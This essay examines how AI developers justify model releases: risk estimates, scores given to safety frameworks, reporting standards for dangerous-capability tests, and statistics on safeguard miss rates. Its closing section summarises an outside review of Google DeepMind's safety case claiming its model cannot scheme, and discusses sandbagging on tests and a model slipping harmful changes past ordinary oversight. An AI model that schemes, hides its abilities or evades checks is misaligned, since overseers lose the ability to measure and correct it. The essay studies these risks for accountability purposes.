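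According to thezvi, Anthropic again determined that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. Its list of benefits had grown to include its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for several state safety laws, and its success in business while acting responsibly.

thezvi gives these claims some credit but thinks the company can't be objective about them, and he sums up the case as "You should see the other guy." The joke identifies a real weakness. If one of the benefits is that a responsible company leads the industry, its size depends on how irresponsible the alternative leader would be. That is a comparison with competitors, and it needs the same facts as a claim about marginal risk. But because Anthropic presents it as a benefit and rates the absolute risks as low, the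 policy's demand for a competitor analysis doesn't apply.

The policy's schedule puts the next Risk Report between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

### What would make a determination checkable

An outsider can't show that a cost-benefit test gave the wrong answer if the developer has published no figures for either the costs or the benefits. The most direct remedy is for developers to state how large the costs and benefits are, which the August report partly does for novel weapons.

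According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt to build a weapon, and a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each actor, or 1 in 50 for about ten actors, which matches the figure thezvi reports as Anthropic's high-end estimate. The lowest figures give 1 in 20,000 for ten actors, which is the lowest estimate he mentions.

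Anthropic's statements about damage make it possible to convert these probabilities into dollars. It writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. For an event ten times as bad as COVID-19, that is equivalent to a 2% yearly chance of another COVID-19, so the expected damages are twice Anthropic's figure. The low-end estimate gives expected damages 400 times smaller, perhaps a few billion dollars. Either risk could be called "low", but it would take much larger benefits to outweigh the higher one.

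The calculation covers the whole danger from novel weapons, but Anthropic's determination should depend on how much of that danger Claude causes. That share may be tiny, but thezvi's account includes no estimate of it. He objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and he thinks several of the probabilities are too low. Outsiders can dispute the numbers only because Anthropic published them.

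For misalignment, the report gives a formula but no numbers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this threat model as more formal than the other two. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability of the problem by the expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that nothing would prevent. It describes these terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", so readers can follow the structure of the argument but can't calculate the risk.

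The usual reply is that nobody can yet supply such numbers honestly. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the probabilities for automated R&D "are difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. There is no past record to estimate them from. The benefits are, if anything, harder to measure, because influence on a state law or on another company's safety practices has no natural unit. An invented figure could also mislead people more than honestly calling the risk "low". Anthropic said in February that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when choosing which threats to prioritise, and otherwise reasons informally.

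This is a good reply to anyone who demands a single total for costs and benefits, but a much less persuasive reason to leave out two things that a developer can provide in words.

One comparison is with not releasing the model, or with releasing it later or to fewer people. Anthropic delayed Mythos Preview and handled it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, and it has no plans to release Model 2. It could explain what benefits it expected to lose in each case, what risk it expected to avoid, and why the balance was different for the models it released. For Model 2, it could also compare heavy internal use with lighter use, since a model kept inside the company could still do damage there.

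The other is the point at which the answer would change. Anthropic has come close to specifying this point for one ability. Its CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can see how far the current scores are from that level, and will be able to tell when a later model reaches it.

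The cost-benefit test has no such threshold. Several ratings rose between February and August without changing the conclusion, so readers can't tell whether another increase would change it. Anthropic could state, for instance, that it would no longer consider the benefits sufficient if any threat reached "medium", or if a competitor with better safeguards offered an equally capable model. Neither statement requires estimating a probability, although the first would require defining "medium".

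thezvi would expect little from such a promise. He thinks that if a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would move the line or find a way to ignore it. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically within the rules, and he thinks they have mostly made good release decisions so far. Still, Anthropic records every change to its policy in a public changelog. If it wrote the turning point into the policy and later moved it, outsiders would at least know that the answer had changed, and could ask what had happened to the risks or benefits in the meantime.

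## What published justifications leave out

Anthropic doesn't say at what point the result of its cost-benefit test would change. Comparisons across companies show that this gap is common. Developers publish a lot about how they look for dangers but almost nothing about how much risk they would accept.

### What the safety frameworks contain

A developer's acceptance criterion, if it has one, should appear in its safety framework. Researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one and had done so. Six others, including Mistral, had made the same promise but published no framework and received no score, so the results make the industry look slightly better than it is.

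The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One or two people did the first scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. The researchers also published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so a company can dispute a particular mark. The latest version of the study gives these results:

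| Part of the framework | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had on each criterion. Copying would help a lot with governance, where a few AI companies have already adopted old ideas such as board risk committees and internal audits. But the company would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks.

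Published justifications leave the acceptance criterion incomplete. No company says how likely a severe harm would have to be before it refused the risk. OpenAI defines severe harm by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, but doesn't state the probability it would tolerate. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Google DeepMind came closest to explaining why its safeguards match its thresholds, but no company showed in advance that such a match would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. Google DeepMind declined to set an acceptance criterion for misalignment because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

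The researchers call their criteria aspirational, so a score of 34% isn't comparable to 34% in a school exam. They also scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced. They disclose that the organisation behind the first round of scoring had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The specific gaps are more informative than the ranking, and anyone can check them by reading the frameworks.

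### Commitments that weakened without a reason

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers compared the old and new wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test the safeguards | Outside teams may receive unredacted publications |
| xAI | The company would notify law enforcement immediately | The company may notify law enforcement |
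| Google DeepMind | One threshold gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | New tests and threat models would lead to an updated safety case | The company may update the safety case if it thinks monitoring makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | The framework named three internal councils | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

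Google DeepMind's new version also introduced a provision that let the company justify a release by pointing to how little risk it added relative to competitors.

The final version of xAI's framework, from August 2025, also left out the specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which, according to the researchers, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity. xAI gave no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen or found them inconvenient.

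The researchers don't assume bad faith, since a company may have learned that an old commitment was a mistake, or simplified its public text while keeping a strict internal practice. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's in February 2026, which the company explained publicly at length. That revision was still a retreat, but critics can dispute the reasons given for it.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

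A framework contains promises, so a study of frameworks can't show what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also looks at tests, incidents and conduct. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

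Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28, and the text of the new edition still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place.

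The institute that publishes the index isn't neutral, because it is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey. A company could oppose the prohibition and still handle a dangerous biology model very well. The index is still useful for finding particular omissions, since these are only two of its 37 indicators and the institute published its evidence, but I would put much less weight on the overall grades.

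### What the model documents contain

System cards give more detail about particular models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. The checklist, set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), gives one point for each criterion a report satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The three reports were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the models' abilities.

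Both gaps weaken the argument from limited capability. If the hypothetical biology model completes six of ten tasks, a reader needs to know whether the tasks resembled real laboratory problems, and whether the model could search the web or try again. Otherwise the reader can't judge whether six is a low score or the result of an easy test. The three reports came out before the checklist, so they show what developers chose to include without it, and newer cards may include more.

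Smaller developers often publish much less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models whose weights anyone can download. Their safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe the tests, the failures or the attacks that weaken its safeguards. A model's popularity had almost no connection with how thoroughly its developer documented it. These omissions matter especially for open-weight models because developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

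*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance measures. Many mentioned safety tests, but few described them in any depth.

### Four kinds of omission

When a published justification omits a reason or result, the developer may never have done the analysis. Or it may have kept the analysis private, removed part of it before publication, or done it only after the decision it should have informed. These failures need different remedies, because requiring a developer to publish its analysis doesn't help if the analysis was never done.

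Some evidence is missing from a justification because the developer never did the analysis. A human uplift trial, which compares how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help, would directly test the claim that novices gain little from the biology model. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies ran such trials on the flagship models it assessed, though it relies on public documents and companies' answers and could have missed an unannounced trial. The framework study reports that Cohere, another AI developer, explicitly declines to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that act and copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on them immature. That choice may be defensible, but it doesn't show that the risks are small.

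Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help malicious people carry out attacks with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Meta didn't disclose the tests' method, their scope or how the results fitted its safety framework. Without these details, readers can't judge how thorough the tests were.

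When a developer publishes no safety analysis, outsiders often can't tell whether it did one. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 AI agents that researchers identified as having frontier levels of autonomy. The developers of the other nine may have run no such tests, or may have run good ones without publishing them.

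**Published but redacted.** Anthropic removes some passages from its Risk Reports before publishing them. Of the four kinds of omission, this is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can compare the complete report with the public one. METR has given its judgment on specific redactions.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The tests could still affect the public release, but they came too late to inform the decision to let staff use the model widely. During that internal use, the model could already have damaged the company's own systems or reached outside them. A late report can be strong evidence about the model without showing that the developer had good grounds for its decision at the time.

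### Reasons to withhold, and replies

The risk of misuse is the best reason to keep some evidence secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that full test transcripts help evaluators verify results and find mistakes, but may reveal hazardous information. It suggests removing sensitive material that isn't central to the results and restricting who can read the riskiest reports. For the biology model, a developer could remove the model's advice on growing a pathogen but still report how many steps it got right.

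Security is a similar reason for withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between openness, which supports accountability and trust, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would misuse it. The trade-off depends on which fact is disclosed. For example, the filter's failure rate is much less useful to an attacker than a working way past it, and much more useful to a reader deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

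The case for trade secrecy is strongest for training methods, customer records and plans for unreleased products. A developer that spent heavily on a better filter can reasonably refuse to give competitors the design. It's harder to see how competitors would benefit from knowing how much risk the developer was prepared to accept.

Legal exposure explains some of the vagueness. The framework researchers accept that detailed commitments may make a company liable, but argue that this is part of the accountability a framework should provide. I find that persuasive as a matter of public interest, though it leaves companies with an incentive to be vague. If one developer promises that fewer than 1% of attacks will succeed and another promises "appropriate" protection, the first takes on more legal risk even if its filter is better. A law requiring both to state a figure would remove that disadvantage.

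Staff who expect to see their memos in a newspaper may also stop writing down their doubts, and a developer's leaders would then decide with worse information. This is a serious objection to publishing every draft and internal message, but a weaker one to publishing the final argument, which staff can write for outside readers while keeping a franker record for themselves. Someone still has to compare the two, because the public version could omit a doubt that nearly stopped the release.

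Developers can address many of these concerns by marking each redaction and giving its reason, as California's SB 53 requires in the documents it covers. A label should describe what kind of material is missing and which conclusion depends on it. Readers learn very little from "withheld for security", but from "two successful attacks on the biology filter, withheld because they still work" they learn that the filter has a known weakness without learning how to exploit it.

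An honest label and a dishonest one can look the same, so someone outside the company should also see the full text. That reviewer can then state publicly whether the missing passages would change a reader's view of the risk, but only if they are free to do so. None of the twelve frameworks in the scoring study promised to let outside evaluators report without interference, although Anthropic's newer policy does allow reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish their disagreements. Reviewers who need more paid work from a company may also hesitate to call its redactions misleading. The Future of Life Institute thinks that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit the independence of the companies' external testers.

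### What a reader needs in order to judge

A detail matters to an acceptability judgment if changing it could change the answer. For the biology model, a developer could divide the material like this:

| Part of the argument | Needed for the judgment | Could stay out of the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might cause harm, how bad it could be, and which dangers the developer excluded and why | The technical steps to a weapon |
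| Capability | Scores, thresholds, sample sizes, conflicting results, the version tested and how hard the testers tried | Most questions and answers |
| Safeguards | How often they fail, against what kind of attacker, and who is exempt | Working attacks and the filter's design |
| Remaining risk | The estimate, its main assumptions and how uncertain it is | Individual users' records |
| Decision | The acceptance criterion and its date, the expected benefits, the alternatives, and any serious dissent | Names of junior staff and unrelated product plans |

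A reviewer still needs some of the material in the last column. A biologist, for example, has to read the questions to judge whether they were any good. The public could make do with one harmless question of similar difficulty and the reviewer's opinion of the rest.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes conflicting results in its lowest level of disclosure to evaluators, and adds confidence intervals and sample sizes at a higher level. The conflicting results seem especially important to me, because if the biology model failed four tests and passed a fifth, a summary that reports only the four failures would be accurate but might still mislead readers.

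The acceptance criterion is one of the safest items in the table to publish because it contains no recipe, password or filter design. Yet it belongs to the part of the frameworks that scores lowest, even when the best practices are combined. Fear of misuse can't explain the low score. Companies might be withholding the criterion out of legal caution, or some might never have settled on one.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases. Publishing reasons must therefore be possible in principle. The difficulty is making them specific enough for someone else to find a mistake.

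### What a score can't settle

The framework researchers checked whether a company described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, and for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hires doesn't understand biology.

A developer can disclose everything about a decision and still decide badly. Suppose the biology developer publishes everything in the middle column of the table, and its criterion permits a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic in return for a slightly better chatbot. That would be a terrible decision, even though the document would deserve high marks for transparency. Another company might make a good decision by canceling a release after one careful meeting, but score close to zero for transparency because it published nothing about it.

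Rankings also depend on what the scorers count. In the framework study, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments on threat modelling and monitoring. The Future of Life Institute also considers research, testing and conduct, and it puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall. Both results can be right, but neither measures whether a particular model from either company was safe enough to release.

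The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The framework researchers may likewise underrate a careful company that publishes little, or overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They say outsiders can't tell whether a company's practices match what it publishes without an independent audit.

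## What evidence would let an outsider check each step

To check each step of a developer's argument, an auditor needs evidence that could have counted against the developer. For example, if a laboratory test is so hard that even a dangerous biology model would fail it, failing the test doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it | Who could see it |
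|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Outside experts work out the routes to harm themselves and find none that the developer missed | A realistic route that the developer left out, or a past case that contradicts one of its assumptions | Public: the outline. Vetted researchers: the technical steps |
| Capability | Low scores despite strong elicitation, on tasks that a dangerous model would pass | Higher scores with better prompts or tools, or transcripts full of refusals and software faults | Public: scores, methods and an example. Vetted researchers: tasks and transcripts |
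| Safeguards | A low miss rate against skilled attackers, and logs showing that the safeguards ran wherever they should | A repeatable bypass, or a group of users whom the filter never covered | Public: miss rates and coverage. Auditor or regulator: bypasses and logs |
| Remaining risk | Incident records and outside measurements that match the numbers in the estimate | More attempts, misses or incidents than the estimate allows for | Public: the estimate and its inputs. Auditor or regulator: incident records |
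| Acceptance criterion | A dated copy that someone outside the company held before testing began | A later date, or an unexplained change after the results came in | Public |
| Decision | Minutes showing that the decision-makers had the evidence and answered objections | Approval that came before the evidence, or a serious objection that nobody answered | Public: a summary. Auditor or regulator: the minutes |

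Vetted researchers are specialists whom a developer or government trusts with hazardous material, such as the questions in a biology test. Auditors can also read internal records, and regulators can demand documents that a developer would rather not share.

### Making a threat model specific enough to be wrong

Nobody can list every route to harm, so an outsider can't fully confirm a threat model. The best check is for outside experts to write their own list before they read the developer's. If the lists match, that gives the threat model some support, though both groups may have missed the same route. If the experts find a realistic route that the developer left out, the developer has to add it or explain why it doesn't matter.

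Outsiders can check a threat model only if it is specific, and one that mentions only "malicious actors" is too vague to dispute. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes an invented example of a good description, in which a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 want to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The example assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups. A biologist could dispute any part of this, for instance by showing that the techniques are easier to learn than the developer thinks.

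### Reporting a dangerous-capability test

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover how a test relates to the threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, how the model performed, how its score compares with a human's, and what the developer concluded. By STREAM's standard, a report that falls short on any of the 28 doesn't give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny.

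The most useful requirement may be that developers say in advance what each score would mean, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence is. In one of STREAM's invented examples, human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing.

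The reader also needs to see some of the test. STREAM requires the developer to show at least one question with a sample answer, which may be partly redacted, and to say whether the example is typical. Vetted researchers should see many more questions, along with full transcripts, which may reveal software faults or correct answers that were marked wrong. If software grades the answers, STREAM requires the developer to say whether anyone compared the software's grades with those of human experts.

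A model's test score can depend heavily on how hard the developer tries to elicit its capabilities. An invented results table in STREAM shows a model scoring 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% with more computing time and the best of five attempts. If the threshold were 60%, only the third result would exceed it, so a developer that stopped at either of the first two could clear the model. A developer should therefore report the prompts, tools, number of attempts and time limits it used, and how the results changed when it varied them. An outsider can most directly refute a claim of limited capability by getting a higher score from the same model.

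Human baselines need the same care. Under STREAM, a developer reports how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and motivated, and how much time they had. A poorly motivated group of experts will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Giving the experts a full day and internet access while the model gets one attempt without tools would have the opposite effect, which would benefit a developer that wants to release the model.

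Published reports have left out details that would have changed how people read them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with the company's earlier models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat human experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

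All three reports in that comparison missed the same seven criteria, including one to state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The thresholds in OpenAI's card for Astra partly address this. STREAM also asks whether the developer registered such conditions beforehand with a credible outside body, which would show whether it set them before seeing the scores.

STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. Readers then depend on how much that body saw and how closely it looked.

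STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a bad test. It also covers only tests of chemical and biological risks that use fixed questions, so trials with human participants and attempts to break safeguards would need further rules.

More recent proposals have a wider scope. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a layer of interpretation for reports of AI tests in general. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes rules for papers at a leading machine-learning conference and lists the materials needed to evaluate five types of safety claim. The rules would cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, even if the test found nothing alarming. They presumably wouldn't cover a system card that isn't submitted to the conference.

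### How one missing number can decide the case

Suppose outside testers make 60 independent attempts to get dangerous help from the biology model, and every attempt fails. That result wouldn't rule out a long-run success rate of one in 50, because at that rate the testers would still have about a 30% chance of seeing 60 failures in a row.

If *p* is the true success rate, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If 60 attempts all fail, that rate is just under 5%. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts that all fail.

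Suppose the developer expects 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year. It estimates that its safeguards miss 1% of them and that each miss has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century on average. The developer's criterion allows 0.02 a year, so the model passes.

If the safeguards miss 10% instead, the expected number is 0.1 a year, or one a decade. That is five times the limit, so the model fails. Even if a developer published its criterion, the number of attempts it expects, and the chance of harm per miss, readers couldn't tell whether the model passed without knowing the miss rate.

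Even a careful developer can have a miss rate of 10%. Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a separate filter blocks 90%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both, but if the same wording defeats both, 10% do. Testing the model and the filter separately would give the same results in either case, so the developer has to test them together.

Gaps in coverage can have the same effect. A filter that misses 1% of the dangerous requests it examines, but never examines 9% of them, misses almost 10% overall. The gap Anthropic found in its misuse classifiers was of this kind. Testers who attack the filter through an ordinary account may never discover such a gap, but an auditor could find it by comparing the filter's logs with the full record of requests.

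In this example, the model passes only if the miss rate is 2% or lower. The 60 clean attempts are consistent with a rate of nearly 5%, so they don't show that the developer meets its own criterion. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 149 clean attempts, or 236 attempts if one succeeded. The attempts must also differ from one another, because 60 rewordings of one trick provide little more evidence than one attempt.

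The chance of harm per miss is much harder to check. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% in the same way would take nearly 3,000 clean trials, each a real attempt to cause a catastrophe, so developers have to ask experts instead. If the experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 1%, the expected number of catastrophes ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 a year even with a 1% miss rate, and the model passes on the lowest estimate but fails on the highest. An outsider can't settle which expert is right, but can check whom the developer asked, how much the experts disagreed and which estimate the developer used.

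Incident records help most when they include harmless misses, meaning misuse attempts that got past the developer's filter but caused no harm. A year without a catastrophe is poor evidence of safety, because it has a 99% chance of happening if the expected number of catastrophes per year is 0.01 and a 90% chance if it is 0.1. But if there are 1,000 misuse attempts in a year, a filter that misses 1% of them lets through about 10 and a filter that misses 10% lets through about 100, so a good record could distinguish the two. The developer would have to look for misses by some means other than the filter, such as having people read a random sample of the conversations it let through. Otherwise, a filter that catches very little will produce a short list of incidents and appear to work well.

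### Dating the criterion and recording dissent

The limit of 0.02 is much less convincing if the developer chose it after calculating 0.01. An outsider needs a dated copy of the limit to confirm that the developer set it before the calculation, as in the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

Outsiders can use a public framework to tell when a developer set its thresholds, if someone keeps the old versions. Developers can change a web page without announcing it, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in their frameworks. Anyone can maintain an archive at little cost. A developer that doesn't want to publish a threshold before a test can deposit it with an outside body instead.

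STREAM gives an invented example of such a deposit. Before testing, a company tells the British and American government AI institutes which five findings would count towards a higher risk level, and that any three would be enough. The findings include scores above the average expert's on at least two tests, a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and attacks on the safeguards that succeed in at least 40% of attempts. The company may change its mind later, but it has to acknowledge the change, so outsiders can argue about its reason without first proving that anything changed.

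The record of the decision should show what the decision-makers knew and who disagreed. STREAM requires a report to state how much time staff had to consider the results before release, and to describe any notable disagreement and how the company handled it. If the last test finished the evening before the release, its results probably had little influence on the decision.

In another of STREAM's invented examples, three of the eight core members of a safety team object to a model's risk rating. One wants a higher rating, another wants four to six more weeks of attacks on the safeguards, and the third expects the model to cross the next threshold within three months. An outside panel votes two to one for the original rating, and the company keeps it but schedules an earlier reassessment. Readers of this record can see how close the decision was, and after three months anyone with access to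 the model can check the third member's prediction.

A record without dissent is harder to interpret, since staff may have agreed or been afraid to object. An auditor can interview them privately and compare what they say with the minutes. The developer can publish a summary without names, and the auditor can confirm that it is fair.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers tried this kind of checking on a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It argued that a model would need both to act unnoticed as skilfully as the best humans and to understand its own situation, and that its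 tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or four months of full-time work in total. They worked from public documents, mainly the safety case, the model card and Google DeepMind's safety framework. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. METR has had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

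The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's first impression would steer the group. They then divided the work of checking the logic, looking for other routes to harm, weighing the test results and building arguments against the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to balance the developer's natural tendency to look for evidence that it was safe.

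Much of their time went into replacing information they didn't have.

| What the reviewers lacked | What they did without it | What they want developers to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident | A defined safety claim, with reasons for its scope |
| A description of the whole system | Drew up a model with 11 components | The system's boundary, including tools, memory, monitors and human overseers |
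| Details of the "internal deployment" | Considered use by Google DeepMind alone and by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Who will use the model, for what, with what access and under whose oversight |
| A log of hazards and a full analysis of routes to harm | Brainstormed routes and developed four of them | Both documents, with an argument that they are complete |
| A target for the risk and an estimate of what remained | Judged for themselves how critical the system was, but couldn't assess the remaining risk | A numerical target, an estimate of the remaining risk and reasons for accepting it |
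| Measurable conditions for when the case would expire | Pointed out that the developer was working to improve some of the same abilities | An expiry period and events that would trigger a new assessment |

The reviewers could still refute some claims without inside information. Google DeepMind argued in part that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems. It was an accident, but it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, and a scheming model might try to introduce such a change. Their other main example, a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, is weaker because it cost more than $460 million, well below the reviewers' own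 threshold of $1 billion.

The reviewers couldn't settle whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The model card cites the safety case, but the company's later framework calls its approach to this risk exploratory. Google DeepMind could resolve the question by stating in one sentence whether it used the safety case in the decision. The answer affects how much weight the criticisms deserve, because Barrett and colleagues applied the standards they would expect of a release decision. A hazard log, for example, is unnecessary for a research paper but arguably necessary for a decision about a model that might cause severe harm.

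The reviewers also couldn't rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Google DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility. A low score could come from a model that can't scheme or from one that can and is hiding it, and they found no measures in the safety case to tell the two apart.

The reviewers also could not establish that the results would carry over to real use. The tests mainly covered the model by itself, while employees might use it with tools, memory and access to company systems. Nine of the 11 tests of whether the model understood its situation also depended on the model discovering the same thing, that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter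 in use. They gave these judgments in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the review method that the team used and recommends, so he had some interest in showing that it works. Some findings, such as departures from the method's preferred structure, matter less than others. But anyone can confirm the most important gaps by searching the safety case for a definition of severe harm or an estimate of the remaining risk. The reviewers praise the safety case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications, and they could criticise it in such detail only because Google DeepMind had published it.

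The team noticed many of the gaps on the first reading. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before spending months on the rest. Future reviewers could save time by first checking that a safety case defines the harm, the system and the decision. Even so, four months of work for a single round of comments is hard to fit in before a release, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a review could go much faster.

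Besides the items in the table, they want developers to name the decision a safety case supports, identify its weakest parts and say what evidence would overturn it. For each test, reviewers should receive the full design, the prompts and tools, the reasons for the thresholds and an account of any precautions against sandbagging. Ideally, reviewers could also run the tests themselves, read transcripts and watch the monitors operate. If a developer can't allow that, it should at least provide sample logs, near misses and proof that its controls were running in the setting the argument covers. When it has to withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists and how the argument uses it.

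The reviewers also expect developers to answer their challenges over several rounds. This review had only one round, so readers don't know which of the gaps Google DeepMind could have filled from its own files.

### Where checking ends and argument begins

Google DeepMind had explained in an earlier paper that it left the threshold for severe harm open because whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is up to society. The reviewers replied that society hasn't agreed on an answer, so the company must say what scale of harm its argument covers. A company may have no special authority to decide how much harm is too much, but it can't finish a safety case without assuming an answer, and it can publish its assumption.

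For the biology developer's limit of 0.02 catastrophes a year, outsiders can likewise verify the miss rate, when the developer set the limit, and whether the executives saw the estimate before they approved the release. No experiment can show that the model's benefits make one catastrophe every 50 years acceptable. People can compare the limit with those in other industries, ask whether those at risk would agree to it, and argue that it should be lower.

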